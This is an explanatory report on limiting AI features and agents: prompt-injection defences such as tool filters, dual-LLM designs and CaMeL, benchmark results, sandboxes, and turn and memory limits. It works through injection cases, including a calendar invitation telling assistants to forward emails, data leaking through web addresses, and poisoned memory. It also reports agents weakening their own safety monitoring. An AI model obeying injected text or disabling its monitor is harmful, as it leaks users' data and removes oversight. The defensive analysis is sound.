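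GPT-4o was restricted to preset voices, but it still generated the sound itself and could drift away from the chosen voice. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a rare case during testing in which the model suddenly continued in a voice like the user's. OpenAI had trained the model to keep to the presets, and added a classifier that compared the output with the selected voice during the conversation and cut it off if they didn't match. The company reported that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests. The restriction therefore relied on a filter, but comparing a sound with a known voice is much easier than judging meaning. People could still use a preset voice to read out a fraudulent script.

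OpenAI has since loosened the restriction for some developers. Approved business customers can create a custom voice if they supply a recording of the speaker's consent. Ordinary ChatGPT users still choose from a list of preset voices.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, limited a media feature only after it had caused harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. X first limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This was an access decision, and journalists soon found that people who didn't pay could still edit images through other parts of the service. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

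The new rule still required software to judge whether a picture showed a real person and what the edited version would reveal, so it was mainly a content filter. Removing the ability to edit uploaded photographs of people would have been closer to a format restriction, but it would also have blocked harmless uses such as changing a background. The announcement also concerned Grok on X, while xAI offered the same image tools through a separate app and website. The Guardian and WIRED reported within days that these still produced sexualised images of real people. Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues got similar results in mid-January and again in late January, although Grok's public account had by then become much more restrained. An operator that removes a media feature should therefore remove it from the system that generates the images, because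 people can get around a block in one app by using the same model elsewhere.

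## Removing tools and network access from AI agents

An AI agent can do harm that a chatbot's reply can't, because it can send emails, delete files and move money. Outsiders can try to trigger these actions through prompt injection. They can word the injected instructions in endless ways, and a filter has to recognise each new wording. But the injection does this harm only if the agent acts, and an agent has a small set of possible actions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated workplaces, the largest of which has only 28 tools.

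Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. This rule works even if nobody recognises the text as malicious.

### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, describes a "lethal trifecta" that could let an outsider steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data to the attacker. The remedy is to remove one of the three. To choose which, the operator can list the private data the agent can read, the content it will see that outsiders can write, and every channel it can use to send data out, then make the least disruptive removal.

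An email assistant has all three from the start because it reads private messages, receives messages from anyone who knows the address, and can send mail. Without private data it would be useless. If it could read only colleagues' emails, it would miss every customer's, and a colleague might still forward something malicious. If it couldn't send mail, it could still leave drafts for the user to send. Willison considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system much less useful, but that depends on the job. For an agent that researches public websites, it may be easier to remove the private data by running the agent in an account with no files or logins.

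Removing an agent's tools for sending messages often leaves other ways for data to get out. A tool that only reads web pages can send data, because the agent can put the data in the address it requests. Links and images that an assistant displays can also carry data out.

The trifecta also tests only for data theft, so it misses other attacks, such as making the agent delete an important message. Operators should therefore consider what an outsider's text could make the agent do with each consequential tool.

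Some operators keep such a tool and ask the user to approve each use. This is easy at a desktop, where the user can read the draft, but much harder by voice or on a smartwatch. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired people approve unsafe actions, and that even a vigilant user can miss data encoded in invisible characters.

### Four designs for the same email task

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send my boss today's meetings about Project A." One calendar invitation came from an outsider, and its description contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address. An ordinary agent still has all its tools when it reads this instruction, so only the model's refusal to follow it prevents the leak.

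Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a similar request to explain some of their designs. Four of their patterns fit this kind of request well. The action-selector and context-minimization patterns, which suited the shop and leaflet chatbots, don't fit well because the assistant has to write something new from what it reads.

In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the model lists the tool calls it will need before it reads the calendar: read today's events, then send one email to the boss's address. The software permits only those calls. The model then reads the events and writes the email.

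The injected instruction can't add a search of the inbox or a second email, and it can't change the recipient, because the user named the boss. But it can still control the email's text, so the boss might read about an invented meeting or receive a request to approve a payment. Other tasks give an attacker more control. If the user says "reply with whatever the sender is asking for", the plan has to include a search of the user's emails, and the sender's message can influence what the assistant looks for and sends back.

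In the **map-reduce** design, the software gives each event to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and can answer only yes or no to the question "Is this meeting about Project A?" Ordinary code then emails the boss the times and titles of the events that got a yes.

An instruction in the outsider's invitation reaches only the copy of the model that reads that invitation. It can put the outsider's meeting on the list or keep it off, which the outsider could also have done by choosing a different title. The boss will still see whatever the title says, but the instruction can't affect the other meetings. The drawback is that the boss gets a list rather than a summary, because no model reads all the events together.

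**Dual LLM.** Willison proposed this design in 2023. It uses two language models (LLMs). A privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The task then runs as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for today's events. The software stores them under a name, such as EVENTS, and shows the model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise the Project A meetings in EVENTS. The software stores the result as SUMMARY.
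3. The privileged model orders an email to the boss containing SUMMARY. The software inserts the actual text as it sends the email.

The injected instruction can corrupt SUMMARY and add to it anything else the quarantined model has seen, so the developers should give that model only the calendar. The email could also carry the instruction to the boss's AI assistant, if the boss has one.

In the **code-then-execute** pattern, the privileged model writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a quarantined model write the summary, and emails the result. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it might send nothing if there are no Project A meetings. The injected instruction can change the summary and influence which branch runs, for example by making it look as if there were no meetings, but it can't add a new branch to the program.

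Because the task is now a program, software can also track where each value came from. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, checks each tool call against a security policy. A policy might forbid the assistant from emailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it, even if the program includes that step.

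None of the four designs suits a request like "do everything on my to-do list", where the agent has to read the list before choosing its tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant will seldom need to choose its actions this way. If they are right, most users lose little from the restriction, but it looks worse on benchmarks with more open-ended tasks.

### Attack success and tasks completed

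AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues combined them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, each with an injected instruction in something the agent reads. Code inspects the simulated inbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might fool it too.

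They also tested a tool filter, which, like plan-then-execute, restricts the agent's tools instead of judging text. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the model picks the tools it needs for the task, and the software disables the rest. If the user wants a summary of some emails, the agent can read emails but not send them. With GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack success rate from about 48% to 7.5%.

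The tool filter can't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases. If attacks succeeded in those cases at the usual rate of 48%, those cases alone would produce an overall attack success rate of about 8%. This weakness may explain nearly all the attacks that still worked.

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, recalculated the results for several safeguards on 76 of the tasks:

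| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| User's request repeated after each tool call | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier that detects injections | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier and the tool filter stopped about the same share of attacks, given the margin of error. But the agent completed 53 of the 76 tasks with the tool filter, 51 with no safeguard, and only 32 with the classifier, which had too many false positives. Repeating the user's request helped honest users most, though Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that it would withstand an attacker who expected it.

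I give completion rates measured without an attack because AgentDojo's rates under attack are harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some injected texts overwrite information the task needs, such as the details of the bill to pay, so no agent could succeed.

The attacks in the table all used the same fixed wording. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, simulated an adaptive attacker by having a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, knowing only how often earlier versions had worked. They used 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 attack cases. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to mislead:

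| Safeguard | Type | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Detection filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detection filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter that rewrites text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits on tools and their inputs | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Planned actions, with a model as judge | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
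| ROPE | Limits on where inputs come from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Program with tracked data | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks got past it. A filter trained to find commands will leave in an injection that reads like ordinary data. The systems that limit actions held up much better. DRIFT got worse, but it also relies on a language model's judgement while the agent works. In some rows, the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed one because the researchers required new wording even where the old wording worked well.

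The loss of usefulness varied widely. Agents completed two fewer of the 57 tasks with Progent and 23 fewer with CaMeL. ROPE did well on both measures, but some of the researchers who developed it also built AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful.

Ma and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how much the user had left open. When the user let the content the agent read determine its actions, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 13 of 24 cases (54%), compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the attacks succeeded in at most 11% of cases in every group, partly because Progent and DRIFT often permitted only reading tools for such open requests. This restriction stops the attacker, but it must also prevent the agent from doing many of the tasks on a legitimate to-do list.

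On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of the 60 tasks with no safeguard, 26 with ROPE and only four with Progent. Adaptive attacks against ROPE succeeded in 2.9% of cases. An operator whose users give open-ended instructions therefore can't assume that a restriction will reduce task completion as little as it does on AgentDojo.

### CaMeL with stronger models and several agents

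CaMeL reduced task performance by 25 to 51 percentage points on the five models that Ma and colleagues tested, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says it keeps performance comparable. Stronger models seem to lose less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. It reduced task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable because Ma and colleagues also switched on CaMeL's data policies.

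Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model had to write its program before seeing any data. The program couldn't add a step if the data turned out to require one. The model also needs a description of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to write one for every tool.

They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In their experiment, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction. Neither the coordinator nor the database agent changed its plan. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outside address.

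The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into a trusted instruction and a separate set of named values. Software refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
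| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can still label a value as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined that value.

The benchmark shows no benefit for GPT-5.5. Shavit got a similar result with GPT-5.2, which followed none of 20 injections without any safeguard. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 14%, even if the trials were independent. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model. Still, safeguards have fewer successful attacks to prevent on newer models, which makes their drawbacks harder to justify. In Ma and colleagues' test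 with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 1.8% to 0.5%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 70% to 40%. That would be a poor tradeoff for an agent that books restaurants, but it could be worthwhile for one that can empty a bank account.

### Mistakes in the rules

Developers increasingly let a language model decide which tools each task may use. Shavit had GPT-5.2 write an allowlist from each user's request, then checked logs of an older agent against these allowlists. They blocked at least one tool call in 16.2% of harmless tasks, mostly because the model had left out a tool the task needed. When Shavit exempted tools that only read the user's own data, that share fell to 8.8% and the estimated attack success rate stayed at 9.6%.

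However, exempting the tool that fetches web pages raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8% in a stricter version of the system, because an agent can send data out in a web address. These figures are estimates from replayed logs, so they assume that a blocked agent doesn't find another route.

*NOMOS* (2026) measures how often a model makes mistakes when it turns a company's written policy into rules for tool calls. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One draft for the shop required customers to log in before the agent could use any tool, including the login tools, so the rule was secure only because it blocked every tool.

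Rules that look correct can also fail. Developers replayed old conversations and found that a rule for a phone company would have refused 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, they repaired a rule that had never taken effect. Successful attacks then fell from 15 of 105 to none, but task completion also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. Operators should therefore test new rules on ordinary past requests as well as on attacks.

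### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organisations using ChatGPT, including businesses, schools and healthcare providers. In June it extended the setting to personal accounts, including free ones. It is optional and mainly cuts off the trifecta's way out. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, it has these effects:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
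|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web and may not show them in ordinary replies; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can use files the user uploads |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
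| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

Stored pages help because a request for a live page goes to the site owner's server, along with any data in the address. A stored copy comes from OpenAI's own network, so the site's owner receives nothing. The drawback is that search results may be out of date or missing.

OpenAI describes the setting as deterministic, meaning it switches features off instead of having a model judge each request. Willison considers this crucial, since a sufficiently devious attack could subvert the model. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI says most users don't need the stricter setting, which is a claim about how likely they are to be targeted.

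OpenAI says that an injected instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. It says data might also leave through apps connected to ChatGPT, unforeseen combinations of features, or newly discovered techniques. The company gives no figures for how many attacks the setting stops.

Apps are probably the largest remaining channel for data leaks. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and app changes that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, and an administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises administrators against letting an app write anything unless they are sure an attacker couldn't see the result. For example, a comment on a shared document can leak data as effectively as an email if the attacker can open the document.

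Users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so someone who needs live search once can keep the protection in their other chats. But the user then has to keep private material out of that chat, and because Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, the chat may still have access to things the user said earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that turning on either Lockdown Mode or Developer Mode turns the other off.

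### Sandboxes and network allowlists for coding agents

Removing individual tools does little to restrict a coding agent that can run any command, because it can write its own program to send an email or delete a folder. The operator has to confine all its commands to a sandbox. A typical sandbox might contain a copy of one project and the software needed to test it, but no passwords or personal files.

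The Next Web reports that researchers hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft through GitHub Actions, a service that runs code automatically, and that all three companies paid the researchers for reporting the attacks.

Cutting off the network entirely gives the strongest protection against data theft, but programmers constantly need to look up documentation and install packages. A network allowlist is the usual compromise. Codex, for example, lets developers turn internet access on or off, list the sites it may reach, and choose which kinds of web request it may make. A developer could permit only requests that fetch data, not those meant for uploading it.

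This compromise still leaves channels open. A request that fetches a page can carry data in its address, and a 128-bit access key takes only 32 hexadecimal characters. The allowlist therefore has to limit requests to trustworthy recipients. Large code-hosting sites are difficult because programmers need them but anyone can open an account. If the agent is allowed to upload to such a site, it could publish private code where an attacker can read it.

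An allowed site can also deliver malicious instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider giving the agent only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions, but judge that this significantly limits its usefulness. An operator can preserve more of that usefulness by splitting the work into two stages. The agent first downloads what it needs in a sandbox that has network access but no private data. The operator then cuts the connection and adds the private code. A malicious package may still damage the project, but it can't send the code out without a connection.

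The sandbox offers no protection once its contents are used outside it. If a hijacked agent writes a harmful command into the project, the command may have no effect until a developer runs the finished program on an ordinary computer, so someone still has to review the code or run it with similar restrictions.

### Enforcing the limit outside the agent

An agent can ignore an instruction to stay off the internet, and a settings file is not much better if the agent can edit it. The operating system, or a separate machine that all network traffic passes through, should enforce the limit using accounts that the agent can't control. The agent also shouldn't control the information used to decide whether an action is allowed. *NOMOS* accepts facts only from tool results and from what the user has typed, so an agent that has read "the user has approved this transfer" in an email can't unlock a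 payment by repeating it.

Limiting an agent's access matters even when no outsider is involved. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent that can reach its own monitor may switch it off while trying to finish a job, so the monitor and its logs should be kept where the agent has no permission to change them.

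A sandbox is also software, and software has flaws. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, could compromise a hardened simulated company network without help. This result makes it unsafe to assume that an agent lacks the skill to escape a sandbox. It doesn't show that any particular sandbox will fail, because the network had no active defenders and breaking into a network is different from breaking out of a sandbox.

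For capable agents, the operator should therefore keep the sandbox on a separate machine, away from valuable systems, and install security updates quickly. If a task doesn't need the network, disconnecting the agent entirely is safer than using an allowlist, because the agent could attack the software that enforces the allowlist. The operator should also test the sandbox again before putting a stronger model in it, because that model may be able to escape a sandbox that contained a weaker one.

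## Limiting conversation length and memory

Earlier messages in a conversation can affect an AI system's next answer even if the system has no tools or network access. A language model doesn't remember a conversation by itself, so the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Everything the model receives this way is called its context. An operator can therefore decide how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

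Three limits are easy to confuse. A limit on conversation length caps how many messages can build up in a conversation before the user has to start a new one. A limit on memory restricts what the software carries from one conversation to the next, such as a note that the user is vegetarian. A limit on total use caps the hours or messages per day, however the user divides them up. Someone who opens twelve short chats every evening may spend four hours a day on the service without ever having a long conversation, while a novelist who returns to the same chat once a month has a very long conversation and little total use.

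These limits address different harms. A model's safeguards may weaken as a conversation grows, which is a reason to limit conversation length. Memory can preserve a false fact or an outsider's instruction long after the conversation it came from. Attachment to an AI companion may depend mostly on how much time a person spends with it. An operator who picks the wrong limit makes the service less useful without preventing the harm.

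### Microsoft's turn limits on Bing Chat

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and a few early testers kept conversations going for two hours. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. The company suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

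Microsoft then imposed a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the context and start a new topic. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* defended the cap by reporting that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is a poor measure of how many people the cap interrupted, because five turns is only ten messages.

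Users asked for longer chats almost at once. Within a week, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, as announced in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. The limits rose to 20 and 200 in March, and to 30 and 300 on 1 June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

The original cap was a third of the length at which Microsoft had noticed trouble, and the June cap was twice that length. Microsoft was changing the product daily, so the model may have improved in between. Microsoft's April description of its safeguards, *The new Bing* (2023), presents the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift", alongside classifiers and standing instructions to the model. None of these announcements gives the number of bad replies before and after the cap, so they are better evidence of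 how it inconvenienced users than of what it prevented. The inconvenience was probably smaller than it would be in other products, since most people use a search engine to get an answer and leave.

### Safeguards that weaken over many turns

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. This figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluation and depends on which conversations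 it chose.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the decline turn by turn on three fairly small open-weight models. They gave each model two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. Averaging their six combinations of model and request gives these results:

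| Reply | Average share judged safe | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 96% | 85–100% |
| 6th | 49% | 38–61% |
| 51st | 31% | 15–44% |

About 70% of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply. A limit of 30 turns would have come far too late for these models, and even Bing's first cap would have allowed much of the decline. As the conversation went on, the simulated user's messages generally became milder, but the replies kept getting less safe. This suggests that the models were reacting to earlier requests and concessions still in the context, which supports clearing that context. But as Salmani and Lewis point out, a message that looks mild can still pursue the same harmful goal.

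Larger models can also weaken within a few turns. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, with an added safeguard in place. On GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Plus, the attack success rate was about 20 percentage points higher when requests escalated gradually over four turns than when they were made in a single turn. With Claude it rose from 23.8% to 44.2%, above the 33.7% for single requests without the safeguard. An operator could hardly prevent this with a turn limit, because an assistant that stops after three turns is of little use.

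*ADVERSA* (2026) found no such erosion in the leading models it tested under sustained pressure. In conversations where the attack failed, the replies varied at first and then settled into refusal. This pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because looking only at failed attacks makes a gradual decline harder to find. But if some models do become more cautious as a user's intentions become clear, a forced restart would help the attacker by deleting the messages that revealed those intentions.

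Conversations can also go wrong when the user is not an attacker. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They replayed parts of these histories to newer models and had another model judge the replies. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time once the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the context. Removing those messages would therefore have prevented only about a quarter of the failures.

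The choice of model mattered more than the length of the context. On the same histories, GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. An extra 100 messages of context added only about 4 percentage points. The effect of length may be somewhat overstated for newer models, because most of the old replies in the context came from GPT-4o, and a newer model might never have written them.

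A short test can miss such differences between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns but diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation, with ChatGPT-5 doing much better overall. An operator should test a model at the conversation lengths its users reach before deciding on a cap.

Long conversations are also harder to filter. Filters that check one message at a time miss harm that builds up gradually, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). An operator can show the filter the whole conversation instead, but then it has to find a harmful passage in a lot of ordinary text. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 filters on this task. WildGuard-7B caught 86% of the harmful material in the shortest texts and 0.09% in texts of about 32,000 tokens, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B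 fell only from 84% to 69%. A cap on length can therefore make a filter more effective by keeping the whole conversation short enough for it to check reliably.

### Memory and attachment

Designers often assume that users will bond more strongly with a chatbot that remembers them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of all earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third's received no information about them.

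People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but memory made no detectable difference to how fast that closeness grew. They also found it increasingly useful and competent, regardless of memory. So in this experiment, removing memory would not have prevented the growing attachment. Limiting the number of sessions might have, but the researchers didn't vary that number.

Memory had some smaller effects. The number of personal details people disclosed per conversation rose faster in the memory group. It averaged 3.34 over the five days, compared with 3.04 in the group without personalisation, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. People in the memory group were also somewhat more willing to accept plausible suggestions from the chatbot, but no more likely to accept impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which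 access to past chats made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

Five days is too short to show what happens over months. The researchers also assigned a new topic each day, so memory was less useful than it would have been in a project lasting weeks. The usefulness ratings therefore don't show that a programmer or a student would lose little without memory.

### Instructions that stay in memory

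For an agent, the more serious problem with memory is that outsiders may be able to write to it. Suppose an assistant reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to send future invoices to a new address, and saves this as one of the user's preferences. Weeks later, in a new chat, the user asks the assistant to send an invoice, and it looks up the address in its notes. A filter that checks that day's messages will find nothing suspicious, because the attack happened in the earlier conversation.

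Memory can also reconnect parts of a system that the operator has separated. An operator might let an agent browse the web in one session without private data, then give it private data and an email tool in another session without web access. Neither session has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. But if the sessions share a memory, an instruction from the web can reach the session that has the private data. This is why Lampson required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does not change memory, and OpenAI warns that injected text can still affect an answer, so the effect may extend beyond a single chat.

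An example with invented numbers shows how much persistence can add to the risk. Suppose that a malicious page has a 2% chance of getting an instruction into memory, and that a stored instruction has an independent 1% chance of causing a harmful action in each later session. Over 200 sessions, a stored instruction would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), so the overall risk from the page would be about 1.7%. If the software deleted each memory after ten sessions, that risk would fall to about 0.2%. An expiry date is worth having even if the operator can't prevent contamination, and most users would hardly miss old notes, such as one about a trip they took last year.

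### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot influences people more the longer they use it. The 3,160 participants, all American voters, first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, when the subject came up naturally. It could do so only briefly and at most once per conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot during those weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

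The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, but about a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason is that the covert chatbot had few chances to argue. Basic income came up in 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. But the third of participants predicted to give it the most chances had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give it the fewest, and their views didn't change any more than the other group's.

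The larger effect took only one conversation, which a daily time limit or a rule that deleted the chatbot's memory every night would have allowed. A turn limit probably would have allowed it too, because the sentences that mentioned basic income in the open conversation came to a median of 212 words, which could fit into a single long reply. A reviewer reading the conversation could easily have seen that the chatbot was arguing for one side. Velez and colleagues also suggest that outsiders audit chatbots' replies to detect covert persuasion.

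Users also still remember a conversation after the chatbot's memory of it is deleted. In an earlier test on the same platform, a chatbot instructed to defend social media shifted people's opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later, long after the researchers had removed the instruction, the shift was still 0.10. It was no longer detectable after about nine weeks.

The experiment tested one fairly obscure policy, using a chatbot instructed to be discreet. It measured political opinions rather than emotional dependence, and it didn't test eight weeks of open argument, which might have had a larger effect than one conversation. It is therefore a poor argument against time limits on companion chatbots, though it does give good reason not to assume that short conversations are safe.

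### Comparing the options

An operator who wants to limit what the past can do has several options besides turning memory off:

| Option | Harm it addresses best | How a user can defeat it | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard turn limit | Safeguards that weaken in long chats | Paste the old conversation into a new one | People with long projects, and distressed users cut off mid-conversation |
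| Fresh context with a reviewed summary | The same, with less disruption | Add back whatever the summary left out | People whose work depends on details |
| Memory the user can inspect | Planted instructions and mistakes | Approve a harmful entry | People who find checking difficult or tiring |
| Memory barred from untrusted sources | Planted instructions | Paste in an outsider's text as if it were their own | People who want an agent to remember what it reads |

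A hard turn limit is the simplest to enforce, but it restricts the number of messages when the risk may come from the amount of text. A user can paste 30 turns from an old conversation into a new chat as a single message. The operator should therefore also cap how much text the context can hold, including pasted text and uploaded files. This second cap may burden honest users more than the turn limit does, because few need to paste an entire old conversation but many will want to upload a long report.

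How much a turn limit burdens someone with a long task depends heavily on where the operator sets it. A programmer who needs 40 turns to trace a fault would have to restart seven times under a five-turn cap, but only once under a 30-turn cap. If explaining the problem again takes three minutes each time, the five-turn cap would add 21 minutes and the 30-turn cap would add three.

Length caps should work differently for distressed users. A chatbot that stops just after someone mentions suicide may leave that person alone at the worst moment, but Moore and colleagues' results suggest that its replies may also get worse if the conversation continues. The operator could suspend the cap when a classifier detects a crisis, and show ways to reach a person. This brings back a content filter and its errors, and some users would learn to fake a crisis to get more turns. That abuse seems worth tolerating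 on a general assistant, where a few extra turns are unlikely to do much damage.

**A fresh context with a summary** lets the user continue with less of the old text. The summary needs review because it can preserve the problem the restart was meant to remove. If a user has spent hours describing imaginary pursuers, a summary saying "the user is being followed" presents the delusion as fact in the next conversation. "The user reports being followed and has slept badly" would be safer. The user may well prefer the first version, so the operator needs a reviewer other than the user.

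A complete reset has the opposite fault, since it also erases signs of danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, the notes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 65% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes, so any loss of usefulness appears small. But the notes scored only 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken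 one could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with someone like a crime novelist.

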